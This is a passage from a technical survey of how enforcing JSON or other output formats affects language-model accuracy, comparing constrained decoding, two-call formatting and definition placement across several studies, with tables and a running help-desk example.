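Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, studied models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters each answered 1,000 generated problems, including short sums, object swaps and true-or-false logic. In one set-up, the prompt asked for JSON, while in the other, software enforced a schema with room only for the answer.

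| | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcing the format barely changed the share of replies that were both valid and correct, which are the only ones a program can use. When the prompt only asked for JSON, the models got 19.7% of the answers right, but 7.7 percentage points of that came from invalid replies, leaving 12.0% usable. Enforcement prevented invalid replies, but the models then got fewer answers right. Nearly all of the newly valid replies had wrong answers, which a parser can't detect.

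The small change in the average also hides large changes for each model. These figures follow from the differences that Ray reports:

| Model | Valid and correct, JSON requested | Valid and correct, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 24.3% | 11.7% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | about 3% | 18.7% |

Enforcing the format roughly halved the larger Qwen model's usable output, meaning valid JSON that was also correct, and increased SmolLM2's about sixfold. SmolLM2 had much more room to improve because it had rarely produced usable output before.

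The type of problem also mattered. When the prompt asked for JSON, the models answered 32.2% of two-step sums correctly, but only 3.3% of their answers were both correct and valid. Enforcing the schema lowered the share of correct answers to 5.3%, though all of these were valid. Accuracy may have fallen because the models had been working out the sums in text that the schema didn't allow.

In another test, Qwen 2.5 1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every reply was valid with or without enforcement, but the share with correct details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when software enforced the schema. All 104 incorrect entries under enforcement included a wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Ray doesn't explain why enforcement affected the duration.

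### The argument that enforcement removes only invalid replies

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that enforcing a format can't reduce accuracy in a fair comparison. For the comparison to be fair, the prompt has to be the same with and without enforcement, the grammar has to allow the format that the prompt requests, and the scorer has to accept only that format.

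Their proof takes a prompt and a fixed piece of reasoning and compares the probability of the correct answer with and without enforcement. Let *Z*ₜ be the total probability of the tokens that the grammar permits at step *t*. Constrained decoding divides the probability of each permitted token by *Z*ₜ, so for any valid answer *Y* of *n* tokens,

*P*(*Y*, enforced) = *P*(*Y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ)

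Each *Z*ₜ is at most 1, so dividing by them can't lower the probability. For Dana's ticket, the permitted priorities had a total probability of 0.45, so enforcement raised the probability of "high" from 0.30 to 0.67.

The proof needs at least one permitted token with a positive probability at every step. The result then depends on two further assumptions:

- The correct answer satisfies the constraint. If it does, enforcement can't lower the probability of that answer.
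- At some step on the way to the correct answer, the constraint blocks a token that the model might have chosen. If this is also true, the probability rises.

The first assumption would fail for the help desk if someone reported a stolen laptop and the schema's list didn't include the correct category, "security". It would also fail if the help desk counted a ticket in a code fence as correct but used a grammar that forbids fences. Nguyen and colleagues count fenced replies as failures for this reason.

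In their experiments, ten open models solved problems under several set-ups, and an eleventh only extracted answers. One set-up put the reasoning in a JSON field before the answer. Another let the model reason in ordinary text and then write a short JSON answer, as in *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026). For each set-up, they compared enforcing nothing, enforcing only the JSON format, and enforcing both the format and a rule about the answer. On the last-letter task, the rule required exactly four letters.

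| Model | JSON throughout: none / format / format and rule | Free reasoning, then JSON: none / format / format and rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% / 1.8% / 2.0% | 53.6% / 53.6% / 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% / 35.8% / 43.8% | 42.5% / 42.6% / 56.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6% / 75.6% / 79.6% | 72.0% / 72.0% / 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 23.1% / 86.7% / 88.9% | 87.6% / 87.6% / 92.8% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.2% / 0.2% / 0.2% | 53.6% / 53.6% / 63.4% |

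Enforcement didn't lower the average in any of these cases, as the proof predicts. Enforcing the format alone made little difference where the model already followed it. The four-letter rule helped more often because it gave the software information about the answer. In one case, the rule changed "H E N E" to "hene". In another, the model had found all four letters but written only "oya", and the rule corrected this to "oyaa".

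Some of the gains in the JSON column are weak evidence of better reasoning, because without enforcement a correct answer scored zero if it was in a code fence. Removing the fences with a program might have raised scores nearly as much.

The same table also shows that requiring a format can greatly reduce accuracy even when enforcing it causes no further loss. SmolLM3 solved more than half of the problems when it could reason in ordinary text but almost none when it had to reason inside JSON, whether or not software enforced the schema. On a harder version with eight names, it got no answers right in JSON, although 97.6% of its unenforced replies parsed. Nguyen and colleagues agree with Lee and colleagues that the loss comes mainly from the requested format.

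Their proof doesn't cover that loss, because it holds the reasoning fixed. They say accuracy can rise or fall when the constraint also applies to the reasoning. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped in mathematics, but it lowered Qwen3.5 4B's score on competition problems by 6.6 points.

The equation also makes Ray's calendar result hard to explain. Every unenforced reply was already valid, so enforcement had almost nothing to block. If the two runs had used the same prompt and settings, and the grammar had accepted every valid entry, accuracy shouldn't have fallen by 43.5 points. The grammar may have been stricter than the validator, for example by requiring one order of fields, or the software may have had a bug. Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy differed between two constrained-decoding programs, and had to patch one of them to make it run. The same problems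 could explain the fall in the Qwen models' usable output.

### Two accounts of how enforcement could cause harm

Nguyen and colleagues discuss two earlier theories in which constrained decoding causes more of the loss in accuracy. One is about what a model can compute if it has to answer immediately.

In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) consider grammars that allow only a finite set of answers, such as "yes" and "no". The model must then answer within a fixed number of steps, however long the question is. Earlier work had shown that one step of a model with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another is believed to lie outside TC⁰. If it does, no model with a fixed number of layers can solve that problem for networks of every size under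 a yes-or-no grammar.

A suitably built model can use intermediate steps to carry out any computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do in that many steps. Banerjee and colleagues therefore extend the grammar from *G*, which allows only the answer, to *RG*, which allows reasoning *R* before the answer. They prove that this restores the lost ability while keeping the answer in the required format.

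This result concerns the limits of the best possible model on inputs of any size. It doesn't predict how many points a real model will lose on school mathematics. It also applies to a free-form reply that gives the answer immediately. It doesn't explain the losses that Lee and colleagues found, because their formats all allowed reasoning.

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation. They call *Z*ₜ, the total probability of the permitted tokens, the "feasible mass". When it is small, constrained decoding forces the model to continue from text it was unlikely to write. They measure the distortion at each step as log(1/*Z*ₜ), which is about 0.8 for Dana's priority field, where *Z*ₜ is 0.45, and 4.6 where *Z*ₜ is 0.01. The distortions add up over the reply and may lead the model toward an answer that is valid but wrong.

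In one example, a model has to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and return only an answer field. With constrained decoding, it returns 27 instead of the correct answer, 14. Since 27 is the value of 2*x* − 1, the model seems to have stopped halfway through the calculation. The cause may be distortion or the lack of room to finish the working.

Reddy and colleagues also measured the costs of asking and enforcing separately, on MATH-500, and got nearly the opposite result from Lee and colleagues. Asking for JSON cost at most 5.2 points, while enforcing it cost another 9 to 28. The table adds a column from their main results, apparently for the same prompt, in which a reply had to be both correct and valid:

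| Model | Free-form, correct | JSON requested, correct in any form | JSON requested, correct and valid | JSON enforced, correct and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
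| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

The last two columns are nearly the same. Most of the answers that seem to disappear with enforcement were in replies that a strict parser would have rejected anyway. This is probably because the models often reasoned before or outside the JSON, and enforcement stopped them. If the schema had only an answer field, as in the example, they had nowhere else to reason. This would also explain why enforcement reduced accuracy much less in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

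The two sides use the same equation but draw attention to different consequences. Enforcement raises the probability of every valid reply, including the wrong ones, and removes correct replies in other formats. Suppose the help-desk model, asked for a JSON record, behaves in three ways:

- In 60% of replies, it discusses the email first and gets the priority right, but the reply doesn't parse.
- In 15%, it writes the record at once and gets the priority right.
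- In 25%, it writes the record at once and gets the priority wrong.

Its content accuracy is 75%, but only 15% of replies are usable. If software requires an opening brace as the first token, only the last two kinds of reply remain. Content accuracy falls to 15/40, or 37.5%, while the usable share rises to 37.5%. Reddy and colleagues would correctly call this a loss in content accuracy, and Nguyen and colleagues would correctly call it a gain in usable replies.

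### What decides the result

The most important condition is whether the model can reason before it answers. In a smaller study with four models, Ray compared an answer-only schema with one that added a short rationale field. The share of replies that were both valid and correct rose from 26.8% to 36.5% with the added field, and to 40.7% when the model solved the problem first and then put the answer into JSON. The help-desk company could similarly add a field for any deadline in the email and place it before the priority field.

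Accuracy can be low even when the schema puts a reasoning field before the answer. Llama 3 8B scored 77% on last letters in Kurt's test and 2.0% in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, although both enforced a schema with reasoning first and a four-letter answer. Kurt's prompt included a solved example that showed how to use the reasoning field, while Nguyen and colleagues only instructed the model to think step by step. The example may account for much of the difference, but adding one doesn't always help. In other results that Nguyen and colleagues report, it lowered enforced-JSON accuracy for five of six Qwen models.

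Schema design matters less when a model has a separate reasoning mode, because the model can work through the problem before the format applies. Reasoning mode removed most of the accuracy loss on the question sets that Lee and colleagues used, but not for every model and task.

Larger models don't always lose less accuracy. Qwen3 32B lost 5.8 points when the prompt asked for a format, nearly as much as Qwen3 8B (6.6), while OLMo 3.1 32B lost 0.9. Training seems to matter more than size. Lee and colleagues also tested four hosted models without reasoning mode. GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points on average, while the newer GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast gained between 1.2 and 2.5. On the logic puzzles, the required structure seems to have helped GPT-5.4 nano and Grok work through the clues more carefully.

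Even so, a newer model can fail in a format it wasn't trained for. GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 59 points when software enforced XML, but didn't fall when it enforced JSON. With XML, the model often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With the same XML prompt, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Upgrading to the newer model would have greatly reduced accuracy, even though every reply was still in the required format.

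The right baseline depends on what the developer could use instead. If a person will read the reply, or a second call can convert it, the baseline is free-form text, and the comparison shows how much accuracy the format loses. If the program needs JSON from a single call, the baseline is prompted JSON without enforcement, scored with the parser the program uses. The company could run the same emails through free-form text, prompted JSON and enforced JSON, and keep a separate count of tickets that are valid but wrong. If prompted JSON is already less accurate than free-form text, changing the decoding software is unlikely to recover the difference.

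## Experiments that separate the task from the output template

In tests by Lee and colleagues, models recovered much of their lost accuracy when they answered in free form first and put the answer into the required format in a second call. Developers can separate the task from the output template in other ways, and a result for one method may not hold for the others.

### Three kinds of separation

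Suppose the help-desk company has a short prompt that mixes intent instructions with an output template:

```
Sort the message into access, hardware or software, reply only
with JSON that has the fields "category" and "priority", make the
priority "high" if the sender has a deadline the same day, and
don't use a code fence.
```

The company could put the two parts in different places within one request:

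```
System prompt:  Sort the message into access, hardware or software.
                Make the priority "high" if the sender has a
                deadline the same day.
Schema field:   {"category": ..., "priority": ...}
```

The template could also go in the user message, after Dana's email. In either place, the model reads both parts before it writes anything.

Another option is to use different calls:

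```
Call 1:  Sort the message into access, hardware or software. Make
         the priority "high" if the sender has a deadline the same
         day. Explain your decision.
Call 2:  Put the category and priority from the text below into a
         JSON object. Don't use a code fence.
```

During call 1, nothing tells the model that the program needs JSON.

The company could also use different components during decoding. The model gets only the task, while separate software steers its choice of tokens toward a template with blanks:

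```
Model:            Sort the message into access, hardware or software.
                  Make the priority "high" if the sender has a
                  deadline the same day.
Format software:  The category is [1 to 3 tokens].
                  The priority is [1 to 3 tokens].
```

Ordinary constrained decoding usually separates less than this, because the prompt still describes the format.

### Where label definitions work best

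A schema can include a description of each field, which may be anything from "the sender's name" to a full set of rules. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) begins with a classifier that kept putting short keyword searches into a category meant for full questions. Rewriting the category's definition in the schema didn't help, but moving the same text to the system prompt did.

Lin had models sort 48 short workplace messages by the order of their argument. For example, "We should cancel the launch. The servers can't handle the load" puts the conclusion before the reason. The four categories had invented names, such as "tomil" and "varek", so models couldn't guess their meanings from the names. Lin moved the same definitions between the schema, the system prompt and the user message, and ran each arrangement five times.

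These are the accuracy figures for models without reasoning mode. The last two columns show accuracy when Lin either added wrong definitions to the schema or required the model to fill in a reasoning field before the label.

| Model | Schema | System prompt | User message | System prompt, with wrong definitions in schema | Schema, with reasoning field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1% | 89.6% | 74.6% | 86.7% | 97.9% |
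| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 91.3% | 68.3% | 93.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73.3% | not reported |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.8% | 52.5% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.9% | 83.8% | 78.3% | 65.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 93.3% | not reported |

Without definitions, most models scored between 21% and 33%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Models therefore use definitions in a schema. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 11 to 13 points higher with the same definitions in the system prompt instead. The other models scored almost the same either way.

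Haiku did best with the definitions in the user message, as it did with long lists of rules in Eliav's experiment. In that experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash did better with the rules in the system prompt. Eliav estimates that its compliance broke down at about 82 rules there, compared with 46 in the user message.

Lin's sample is small, so the 12.5-point difference for GPT-4.1 amounts to only six of 48 messages. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if six messages improved and none got worse, but about 11% of the time if eight improved and two got worse. Lin doesn't report how many improved and how many got worse, and repeating the same 48 messages five times can't show how the results would change with other messages.

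The notation of the definitions may also matter as much as their location. When Lin kept the definitions in the system prompt but wrote them as a block of JSON, GPT-5.4 scored 78.8%, about the same as with the definitions in the schema. GPT-4.1 fell to 82.9%, a drop about half as large as with the schema. Part of the drop seen with the schema may therefore come from writing the definitions in JSON.

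### When the prompt and the schema disagree

For the conflict test, Lin left the correct definitions in the system prompt and gave each category another category's definition in the schema. Haiku's accuracy fell to 7.1%, far below chance, so it must have been following the wrong definitions most of the time. GPT-5.5 lost 27 points without reasoning mode and 24 with it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 changed by less than three points, which is little more than one message. Lin writes that under conflict the schema influenced even the models that made less use of it, but the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 results don't support that.

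A conflict like this could cause a model upgrade to lower accuracy. Suppose the company updates a definition in its prompt but forgets an old copy in the schema. With GPT-5.4, the old copy might do no harm. In Lin's test, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 raised accuracy from 91.3% to 100% when only the system prompt held definitions, but lowered it from 93.8% to 73.3% when the schema contradicted them. The company would probably conclude that the new model misreads the prompt. The loss would probably be smaller in practice, because real conflicts are usually milder than Lin's, in which every definition in the schema was wrong.

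Models treat field descriptions as instructions, and some follow them over the prompt, so a schema can affect the content of a response as well as its form. Lin advises developers to treat the prompt and schema as a single set of instructions and to keep one master copy of every definition. If one person edits the prompt and another edits the schema, they are likely to create the conflict that Lin tested.

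However, the same results don't favor mixing the two parts. A kind of separation, with the definitions in the system prompt and not in the schema, was the best arrangement, or within two points of it, for every model except Haiku. The company could follow Lin's advice by stating its deadline rule once, in the system prompt, and checking that no field description repeats or contradicts it.

Lin moved only the definitions, which are intent instructions, so the experiment can't show whether format instructions interfere with the task when placed beside it. Lin also tested tasks with several fields and found no reliable effect of placement, so the result may not apply to the company's ticket, which has more than one field.

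The reasoning field had a larger effect than placement. It raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points in all five configurations that had room to improve and for which Lin reports a result, including Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning mode on, which went from 81.7% to 99.2%. That gain is surprising because the model could already reason before it answered, but it may have done little reasoning on such short messages until the schema required some. Lin didn't try the field with the definitions in the system prompt, so it's unclear whether placement still matters once the model has to write out its reasoning.

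### Solving first and formatting afterwards

Putting the template in a separate call stops it from affecting the model while it works out the answer, whereas moving it elsewhere in the same request does not. A separate call helps whether the accuracy loss comes from asking for the format or from enforcing it, which is useful because the source of the loss varies. In tests of three open models in Verma's book, the effect of asking for JSON ranged from a 3.4-point loss in accuracy to a 5.7-point gain. Enforcing JSON then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

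Reddy and colleagues developed a two-call method to reduce the distortion they attribute to constrained decoding. The model first writes a free-form draft. A second call includes that draft in its context and produces the JSON with the schema enforced. If the draft ends with the answer, an opening brace becomes a likely next token, so constrained decoding has less probability to redistribute.

These are the results on MATH-500. The free-form column counts correct answers in any form, while the other two require valid output as well:

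| Model | Enforced, one call | Draft, then enforced | Free-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.0% | 19.8% | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 15.0% | 38.2% | 45.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 33.4% | 46.8% | 54.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.6% | 52.8% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 35.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 47.6% | 58.6% | 76.0% |

The draft helped every model and raised the average across four sets of problems from 32.9% to 43.5%. But if the one-call schema only had a field for the answer, adding a reasoning field might have produced some of that gain.

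Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tried to get the benefit of two steps in a single reply by telling the model to reason in ordinary text and then write the result as JSON. Fan compared this with a long template that required JSON throughout, including fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step. The test used 100 hard competition math problems.

| Model | Free-form | Reasoning, then JSON | JSON throughout |
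|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 82.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 58.3% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 56.7% | 37.4% |

Fan concludes that models with little capacity to spare should think first and format later. But the two JSON prompts differed in length as well as in the order of the steps. The long template took 1,774 characters, while the entire reasoning-first prompt took 522. Simplifying the template worked at least as well as delaying it. When Fan used a short template with one reasoning field and an answer, without separating reasoning from formatting, Haiku scored 90.3%, GPT-4o 58.7% and GPT-4o mini 58.3%.

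Much of Haiku's loss in accuracy also came from the limit on reply length. With the long template, 49% of its replies reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. Raising the limit to 8,192 increased its accuracy from 52.5% to 84.0% with no change to the prompt. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one, so truncation can't explain its loss.

Removing any chance to reason hurt accuracy most. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to answer through a function call, the model usually sent only the arguments and got 10% of the problems right. It got 59% right when it could reason in one turn and make the call in the next.

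Some developers have adopted two calls without measuring the benefit. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of model-driven agents, lets a model answer in plain text and has a second model, GPT-4.1 mini by default, convert the answer to JSON. *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a code-review tool at the Indian company Tata 1mg that works similarly. Its second call also asks the model to correct its first review, so any improvement could come from the correction. The tool shortened code reviews in a month-long trial, but the trial used an earlier, single-pass design. Both projects cite the 2024 study by Tam and colleagues as their reason for separating the steps.

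### Doing the task first and recording it afterwards

*FlowMind* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to programs that use tools. The model has to solve a task by calling functions and also produce a workflow, a graph of those calls that a program can run again on new inputs. In the two-stage version, the model first solves the task with the ordinary functions. It then loses access to them and builds the graph from the record of what it did.

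The benchmark has 141 tasks with 694 test inputs. The table gives the share of tasks for which the workflow passed. ReAct alternates reasoning with function calls, and Plan-and-Execute writes a plan before making any calls.

| Model | ReAct, one stage | ReAct, two stages | Plan-and-Execute, one stage | Plan-and-Execute, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 18.4% | 17.7% | 21.3% |
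| Qwen3 14B | 14.9% | 21.3% | 20.6% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.3% | 21.3% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.3% | 26.2% | 24.1% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 23.4% | 32.6% | 35.5% |

Separation helped in eight of the ten comparisons, made no difference in one and hurt GPT-5 in the other. The gains were largest for the smallest model. Valid form was again a poor indicator of correct content. With two-stage Plan-and-Execute, Qwen3 8B built a valid graph for 87% of the tasks, but only 21% of its workflows passed.

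A simple reminder may account for about two thirds of Qwen3 8B's gain from full separation. In the one-stage version of ReAct, the model often finished the task and stopped without building the graph. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a version that asked for the graph afterwards if it was missing but left all the functions available. This raised the pass rate from 4.3% to 15.1%, while full separation raised it to 20.4%.

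In an appendix experiment, Qwen3 8B, which the discussion calls a 7B model, had a 0% pass rate under all four methods when JSON mode was on for every call. Three of the four methods succeeded without JSON mode. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict formatting can be catastrophic for small models because it suppresses their reasoning.

That 0% comes from one test case. The runs without JSON mode also benefited from a parser that could find JSON inside other text and retry after a failure. Liu and colleagues report that the model often wrote malformed JSON with JSON mode on, which the setting should prevent unless replies were cut off or the setting didn't work properly. The FlowMind result is a good reason to test JSON mode before using it in such a program, but it doesn't estimate how often small models fail.

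### Separating the task and the format during decoding

Deng, Kung and Peng (2025), in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, took the format instructions out of the model's prompt altogether. Their method, DeCo-G, gives the template to a separate module that estimates how likely the reply is to end up in the right format. It works as follows:

1. The developer trains a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, to imitate the language model. Deng and colleagues used over a million replies to a thousand different instructions.
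2. Software turns the template into a finite automaton, a set of states that records which parts of the template the reply has completed. A template consists of fixed phrases and blanks with a minimum and maximum length.
3. The language model receives only the task and calculates a probability for each possible next token.
4. For each of those tokens, the module estimates the probability that the finished reply will fit the template. This would be impractical with the language model itself, but the simpler model can add up the probabilities of all possible continuations efficiently.
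5. The software multiplies the two probabilities, rescales the results to add up to one and chooses the next token.

In symbols, with α for the required format, *x*ₜ for the next token and *x*₍<ₜ₎ for the text so far,

*P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₍<ₜ₎, α) ∝ *P*_LM(*x*ₜ | *x*₍<ₜ₎) × [*P*_FEM(α | *x*₍<ₜ₎, *x*ₜ)]^γ

*P*_LM is the language model's probability and *P*_FEM is the format module's estimate. The exponent γ controls how much weight the format gets. Deng and colleagues set γ to 1 for Llama and 2 for the Qwen models.

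Suppose the reply must contain "The final answer is", and the model has just written "The". The model gives "total" a probability of 0.8 and "final" 0.2. The module estimates that the reply will fit the template with probability 0.2 after "total" and 0.9 after "final". With γ at 1, multiplying each word's two probabilities gives 0.16 for "total" and 0.18 for "final", so the probability of "final" rises to 0.53. With γ at 2, it rises to 0.84. A simple filter would leave the original probabilities unchanged, because the required phrase could still appear later after either word.

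Templates with several blanks could make the automaton very large. If it had to track the length of every earlier blank, five blanks of one to five tokens each would give 5⁵, or 3,125, combinations. Deng and colleagues merge all the paths at the next fixed phrase, so the number of states grows in proportion to the number of blanks times their maximum length, here 5 × 5.

They compared DeCo-G with prompts alone, with templates enforced by Outlines, and with Ctrl-G, an earlier method whose simple model learned from text written without instructions. These are the accuracy figures for school mathematics:

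| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, sentence | 82.3% | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Prompt only, JSON | 51.8% | 74.8% | 61.4% |
| Outlines, sentence | 81.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Outlines, JSON | 75.7% | 79.0% | 90.6% |
| Ctrl-G | 61.6% | 84.9% | 88.7% |
| DeCo-G | 85.2% | 88.6% | 91.7% |

DeCo-G did best with all three models, and every reply fit the template. But that template was the sentence "The final answer is ...", so the fairest comparison is with the other results for sentence output. In that comparison, it beat the plain prompt by 1.2 to 5.0 points. Some of this gain may come from format alone, since 2% to 4% of the plain prompt's replies lacked the required sentence. DeCo-G wasn't tested with JSON output in these experiments, so its large advantage over prompted JSON doesn't show that it would work as well for JSON.

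The gains on other tasks were smaller. One task was to find who did what in a news text. On the measure that also checks each participant's role, DeCo-G beat the best baseline by 0.9 points for Llama, tied with it for Qwen3 and fell slightly behind it for Qwen 2.5. When the models graded summaries, DeCo-G's average correlation with human grades exceeded the best baseline's by less than 0.01 for each model.

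DeCo-G has to change the probability of every token, so the help-desk company couldn't easily use it with a hosted model. Each new model also needs its own hidden Markov model, which the company would have to train after an upgrade before it could run its tests.

### A reasoning template inside a production prompt

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) examined what happens when a prompt combines instructions about reasoning with instructions about style. Jo tested this with a single question: if the car wash is 100 meters away, should you walk or drive there to wash your car? The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

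Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a ten-line prompt with instructions to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result. The model answered correctly in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials when the test was repeated. Jo then used the same four steps inside the prompt of InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product with more than 60 lines of instructions. The model got 0 of 20 right with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

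Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may have led the model to answer before reasoning. In a separate manual test, the model began its reply with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, stated that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. A program or user that read only the first line would have got the wrong answer.

This example makes the explanation plausible, but the main results only partly fit it. If the model had usually answered first and then reasoned properly, many of its replies should have mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. With the first profile, none did. The production prompt also included instructions to act as a job candidate and to use 30 to 60 words for most answers, which may have left too little room for the four steps. Jo didn't remove these instructions one at a time. Jo also blames the instruction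 "Point first", which doesn't appear in the published prompt.

The experiment still shows that a reasoning template that works perfectly alone can fail completely in a real prompt. The company should test its deadline rule inside the full system prompt, including every rule about tone and length. Jo didn't try the obvious way to separate reasoning from the interview style, which is to reason in one call and apply the style in another.

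### Whether separation helps newer models more

No study seems to have tested older and newer models on prompts that differ only in whether the output template is separate from the intent instructions. The claim that newer models benefit more from this separation therefore rests on indirect evidence, which is mixed.

Lin's experiment includes successive models, but it varies the placement of the definitions, not the template. GPT-5.4 scored 11 points higher with the definitions in the system prompt than in the schema, while GPT-5.5 scored the same with both. Placement may matter less for newer models, though the conflict test suggests the opposite. The gap may instead have disappeared only because the task was too easy for GPT-5.5, which scored 100% in every condition.

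Fan came closer to isolating the template by writing a prompt that asked for the same analysis as the long JSON template but in ordinary prose. Switching from this prompt to JSON lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 19 points and Haiku 4.5's by 28, but barely lowered Sonnet 4.6's. These models differ in size and maker as well as age, and much of Haiku's drop came from truncation. Sonnet's result is also less certain because its score on the long template fell from 93% to 60% and 63% in later reruns, while its other scores stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, which outsiders can't check.

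Jo's ten-line prompt worked better on Sonnet 4.6 than on Sonnet 4.5, where it succeeded in 17 of 20 trials. But Jo ran the long prompt only on Sonnet 4.6, so the comparison can't show whether extra instructions hurt the newer model's performance more.

A direct test would need to run a mixed and a separated prompt, with the same wording, on two versions of one model. Suppose separation raised the share of valid and correct tickets from 80% to 82% on the old version and from 76% to 84% on the new one. The gain would be six points larger on the new version, which would support the claim if the difference held over enough emails. A test on the new version alone would show the eight-point gain but not whether the old version gained as much.

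### What the extra step costs

A second call makes the user wait longer, and the model has to read the first reply as new input. But separation can save tokens when it keeps a model from doing two tasks at once. In FlowMind, two-stage Plan-and-Execute produced 34% to 72% fewer output tokens than the one-stage version, although two-stage ReAct produced 23% more with Qwen3 32B. These figures exclude the input tokens used to read the record again.

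A smaller model may be enough for the formatting call. Reddy and colleagues got about 91% on school mathematics with a 7B model writing the draft and a 1.5B model writing the JSON, compared with 86% for a 14B model that wrote enforced JSON in one call. DeCo-G needs no second call, but it took 1.67 times as long per token as ordinary generation. Outlines took 2.64 times as long in the same test.

The formatting step can also make a correct answer wrong. If the free-form answer is right with probability *a* and the second call preserves a right answer with probability *c*, the final record is right with probability *a* × *c*, ignoring cases where the second call happens to correct a wrong answer. Suppose the help-desk model gets 90% of tickets right in free form and 85% in a single JSON call. Separating the steps then improves accuracy only if the second call preserves more than about 94% (85/90)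 of the right answers.

Some second steps do much worse. If the drafts on MATH-500 were as accurate as free-form replies, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only about 74% of its correct answers (52.8/71.4), though stricter scoring of the final object may explain part of the loss. In one FlowMind analysis, Qwen3 8B completed 115 of 200 tasks in the first stage but then built a wrong workflow for 71 of those 115. Output can be valid and still contain such errors, so the company would have to save the free-form answer and compare its category and priority with those in the JSON. When they differ, the company can repeat the formatting call without paying to solve the ticket again.

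## Effects of strict formats on control and on richness of content

The category and priority on Dana's ticket each have one right answer, so the help-desk company can judge a format by how often the record is valid and correct. Summaries, game designs and suggestions have many acceptable versions, and some contain much more than others. A strict format gives the developer more control over their form, but it may exclude useful content or make replies more alike.

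### How researchers measure richness

The simplest measure of how rich a response's content is is its length, but padding increases length too. "The employee has contacted the help desk about a problem with logging in to a site" has 16 words. "Payroll site rejects password since 8 a.m.; hours due by 5 today" has only 12 but gives a technician much more information.

Researchers can also count completed fields, but a model may fill a required field with a guess.

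To measure variety, they run the same prompt many times and compare the replies. One method converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the distance between every pair:

variety = average of 1 − cos(**e**ᵢ, **e**ⱼ)

Here **e**ᵢ and **e**ⱼ are the embeddings of two replies. Replies with the same meaning score close to 0, and unrelated replies score close to 1.

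Nonsense can also raise a variety score. In *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation*, Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a small model write text with only one word banned. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 more than tripled the number of distinct three-character sequences. But the text's perplexity, which measures how improbable it is according to another language model, rose from 55 to about 55,000, which suggests that much of the text was probably gibberish.

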